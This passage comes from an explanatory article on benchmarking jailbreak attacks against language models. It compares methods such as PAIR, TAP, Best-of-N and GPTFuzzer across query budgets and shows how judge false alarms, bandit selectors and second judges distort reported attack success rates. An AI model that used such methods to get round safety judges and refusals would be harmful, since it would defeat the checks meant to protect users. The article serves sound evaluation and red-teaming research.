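| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 44.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 54.4% |

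The best method is the same at every budget, but the ranking of the others changes a lot. PAIR is last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. Best-of-N, which only sends random variations of the prompt, overtakes the more elaborate TAP at around 30 calls. On Llama-3.1-8B and a different set of 200 requests, TAP scored 60.5% and Best-of-N 43.5% with five calls, but with 100 calls TAP scored 91.5% and Best-of-N 96.0%.

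GPTFuzzer, which chooses its starting prompts with UCB, finished last at 100 calls. The comparison includes no version of GPTFuzzer with random selection, so it doesn't show whether UCB caused the poor result. The way GPTFuzzer rewrites prompts may be the cause. Its pool holds up to 30 prompts, so 100 calls may also be too few for UCB to learn much, as in FormatSpread's test.

Methods that make the same number of calls to the target model can differ in how much computing they use overall. To reach 60% success on Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed one target call but an average of 17.5 calls to the model that writes its prompts. PAIR needed 13 target calls and 7.1 writing calls. He et al. argue for counting target calls because every method makes them, outsiders can count them, and providers limit them. For a developer who tests its own model and pays for all the computing, total cost may matter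 more.

The rankings also depend on chance and on the choice of prompt writer. He and colleagues resampled the requests 2,000 times and found the broad pattern stable, but resampling doesn't measure how the results would vary if they ran the attacks again. Some results suggest that rerunning the attacks could matter. With gpt-oss-120b, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 0% of 200 requests on one benchmark and 47% of 100 on the other. With a different prompt writer, the success rates were 22% and 26%.

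An earlier ranking of two methods can also reverse for reasons beyond the number of calls. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on the model Vicuna. The first led by 64% to 32% under the original settings but trailed by 16% to 66% when both had at most five responses. The new settings also reduced the first method's separate searches from five to one, so the response limit explains only part of the change.

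### What judge errors do to a rate

Suppose a model gives a harmful response 2% of the time, and the judge detects 90% of harmful responses but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. In 1,000 responses, the judge would on average flag 18 of the 20 harmful responses and 49 of the 980 safe ones.

| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 18 | 49 | 67 |

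The reported rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true one, and 73% of the flagged responses are safe. The judge looks accurate, but harmful responses are so rare that even a small false-alarm rate outweighs them. The general formula is

expected ASR = d · h + f · (1 − h),

where h is the true rate of harm, d the judge's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. If the developer then halves the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 6.7% to 5.9%.

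An evaluator who knows d and f can solve for h:

h = (ASR − f) / (d − f).

With the numbers above, this gives 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%. But the result is very sensitive to f when harm is rare. With the same 6.7%, the estimated harm rate rises to 3.1% if the true false-alarm rate is 4% instead of 5%, and falls to 0.8% if it is 6%.

Comparisons go wrong when the judge's errors differ between models, even if its overall accuracy doesn't. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are each harmful half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The first model's attack success rate is measured as 46% if the judge detects 76% of its harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones. The second's is measured as 60% if those figures are 90% and 30%. Real judges can also disagree about which model has the higher rate. In an earlier study they cite, a rule-based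 judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target model and attack method, which few studies do.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters by scoring eight attack methods on three small models with three judges. The first judge was a list of refusal phrases, the second was a trained classifier, and the third was the model Qwen3-30B with written criteria for rating how specific and convincing a response is. The success rate for translating requests into less common languages was 96.0% with the first judge, 62.7% with the second and 2.7% with the third. Many of the responses contained neither a refusal nor any help. The researchers read the 50 responses selected for Vicuna and found that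 31 had only translated the request back into English.

More attempts mean more chances for a false alarm, as in the HarmBench results for Adaptive Instruction Composition. Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each. With one response per request, none had counted as a success. When all 100 were scored, at least one counted as a success for every request under the refusal list, for 80% of requests under the classifier and for 50% under Qwen3-30B. One researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. So repetition did produce harmful responses, but the refusal list gave more than double the rate from the informal reading. Neither Qwen3-30B nor the informal reading has been checked against independent labels, so the true rate is uncertain.

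This affects *Fair ASR* too, since one classifier, Llama Guard 4, decided both when to stop each search and whether it had succeeded. Some of the rise between 10 and 100 calls could be accumulated false alarms. As a partial check, He and colleagues also used GPT-4o with a strict rubric to score the results from a set of eight fixed templates. Llama Guard 4 gave success rates of 89% on gpt-oss-20b and 82% on gpt-oss-120b, while GPT-4o gave 86% and 76%. The judges nearly agreed on those totals, but false alarms have much less chance to accumulate over eight attempts than over 100.

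### How a selector finds the judge's mistakes

A selector makes judge error worse because it looks for whatever the judge rewards. Suppose strategy A produces a harmful response 10% of the time, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. Strategy B produces harm only 1% of the time, but its responses look odd and the judge wrongly flags 15% of the safe ones. With 90% detection for both, the average rewards are

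A: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.108

B: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.99 = 0.158.

A bandit that learns well will choose B. The reported success rate then rises from 10.8% to 15.8% while true harm falls from 10% to 1%. Unlike the winner's curse, this error doesn't shrink with more trials, because a larger budget makes the bandit more likely to choose the wrong strategy.

Nguyen and colleagues' results show how this could happen with real judges. A bandit choosing among their eight methods with the refusal list as its reward would tend to settle on translation, which has the highest average score under that list. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, translation would be the worst choice of the eight.

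### What a second judge can rule out

The usual remedy is to use one judge for the reward and another for the final score. Red-Bandit does this, although its final judge is a list of refusal phrases. A separate judge can reveal that the search exploited a quirk of the first one. If the success rate falls from 60% to 10% under the second judge, that is probably what happened, or the two judges apply different criteria.

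Agreement between the judges is weaker evidence, because they may make the same mistakes. In the table of 1,000 responses, suppose the second judge also has 90% detection and 5% false alarms. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, both flag about 16 harmful responses and two or three safe ones, so only 13% of the responses flagged by both are false alarms. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's false alarms, that share rises to 60%.

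In the translation results, the refusal list and the trained classifier shared a mistake. Both ranked translation first, so if an evaluator had searched with the list and checked the winner with the classifier, the check would have seemed to confirm the result. On Vicuna, the classifier counted 40 of the 50 selected responses as successes, but 31 of the 50 only translated the request, so at least 21 of the 40 were false positives.

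A second judge's published accuracy may not apply either. Its developers usually measure it on ordinary responses, while a search delivers responses that the first judge has already selected, and these may be unusually confusing. The evaluator should have people label a random sample of the selected responses to measure the second judge's errors on them. With 100 labelled responses, the standard error of the false-alarm share is at most 5 percentage points. The evaluator also needs a labelled sample of unflagged responses to find harm that the first judge missed. The medical study's pattern list, for example, would miss a dangerous answer that contained none of its patterns.

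Some tests can determine whether an attack succeeded without relying on a judge's opinion. In its browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade attacks and acknowledged that the grader might produce false positives, though it missed almost no real successes. The reported attack success rate for a single model is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, but comparisons between models can still mislead if false positives are more common for some than for others. In the later browser test of Opus 5, a program inside each test environment checks whether the injected instruction succeeded. This works when success is an action, such as sending a file to the wrong address, but a judge is still needed when the harm lies in the text itself.
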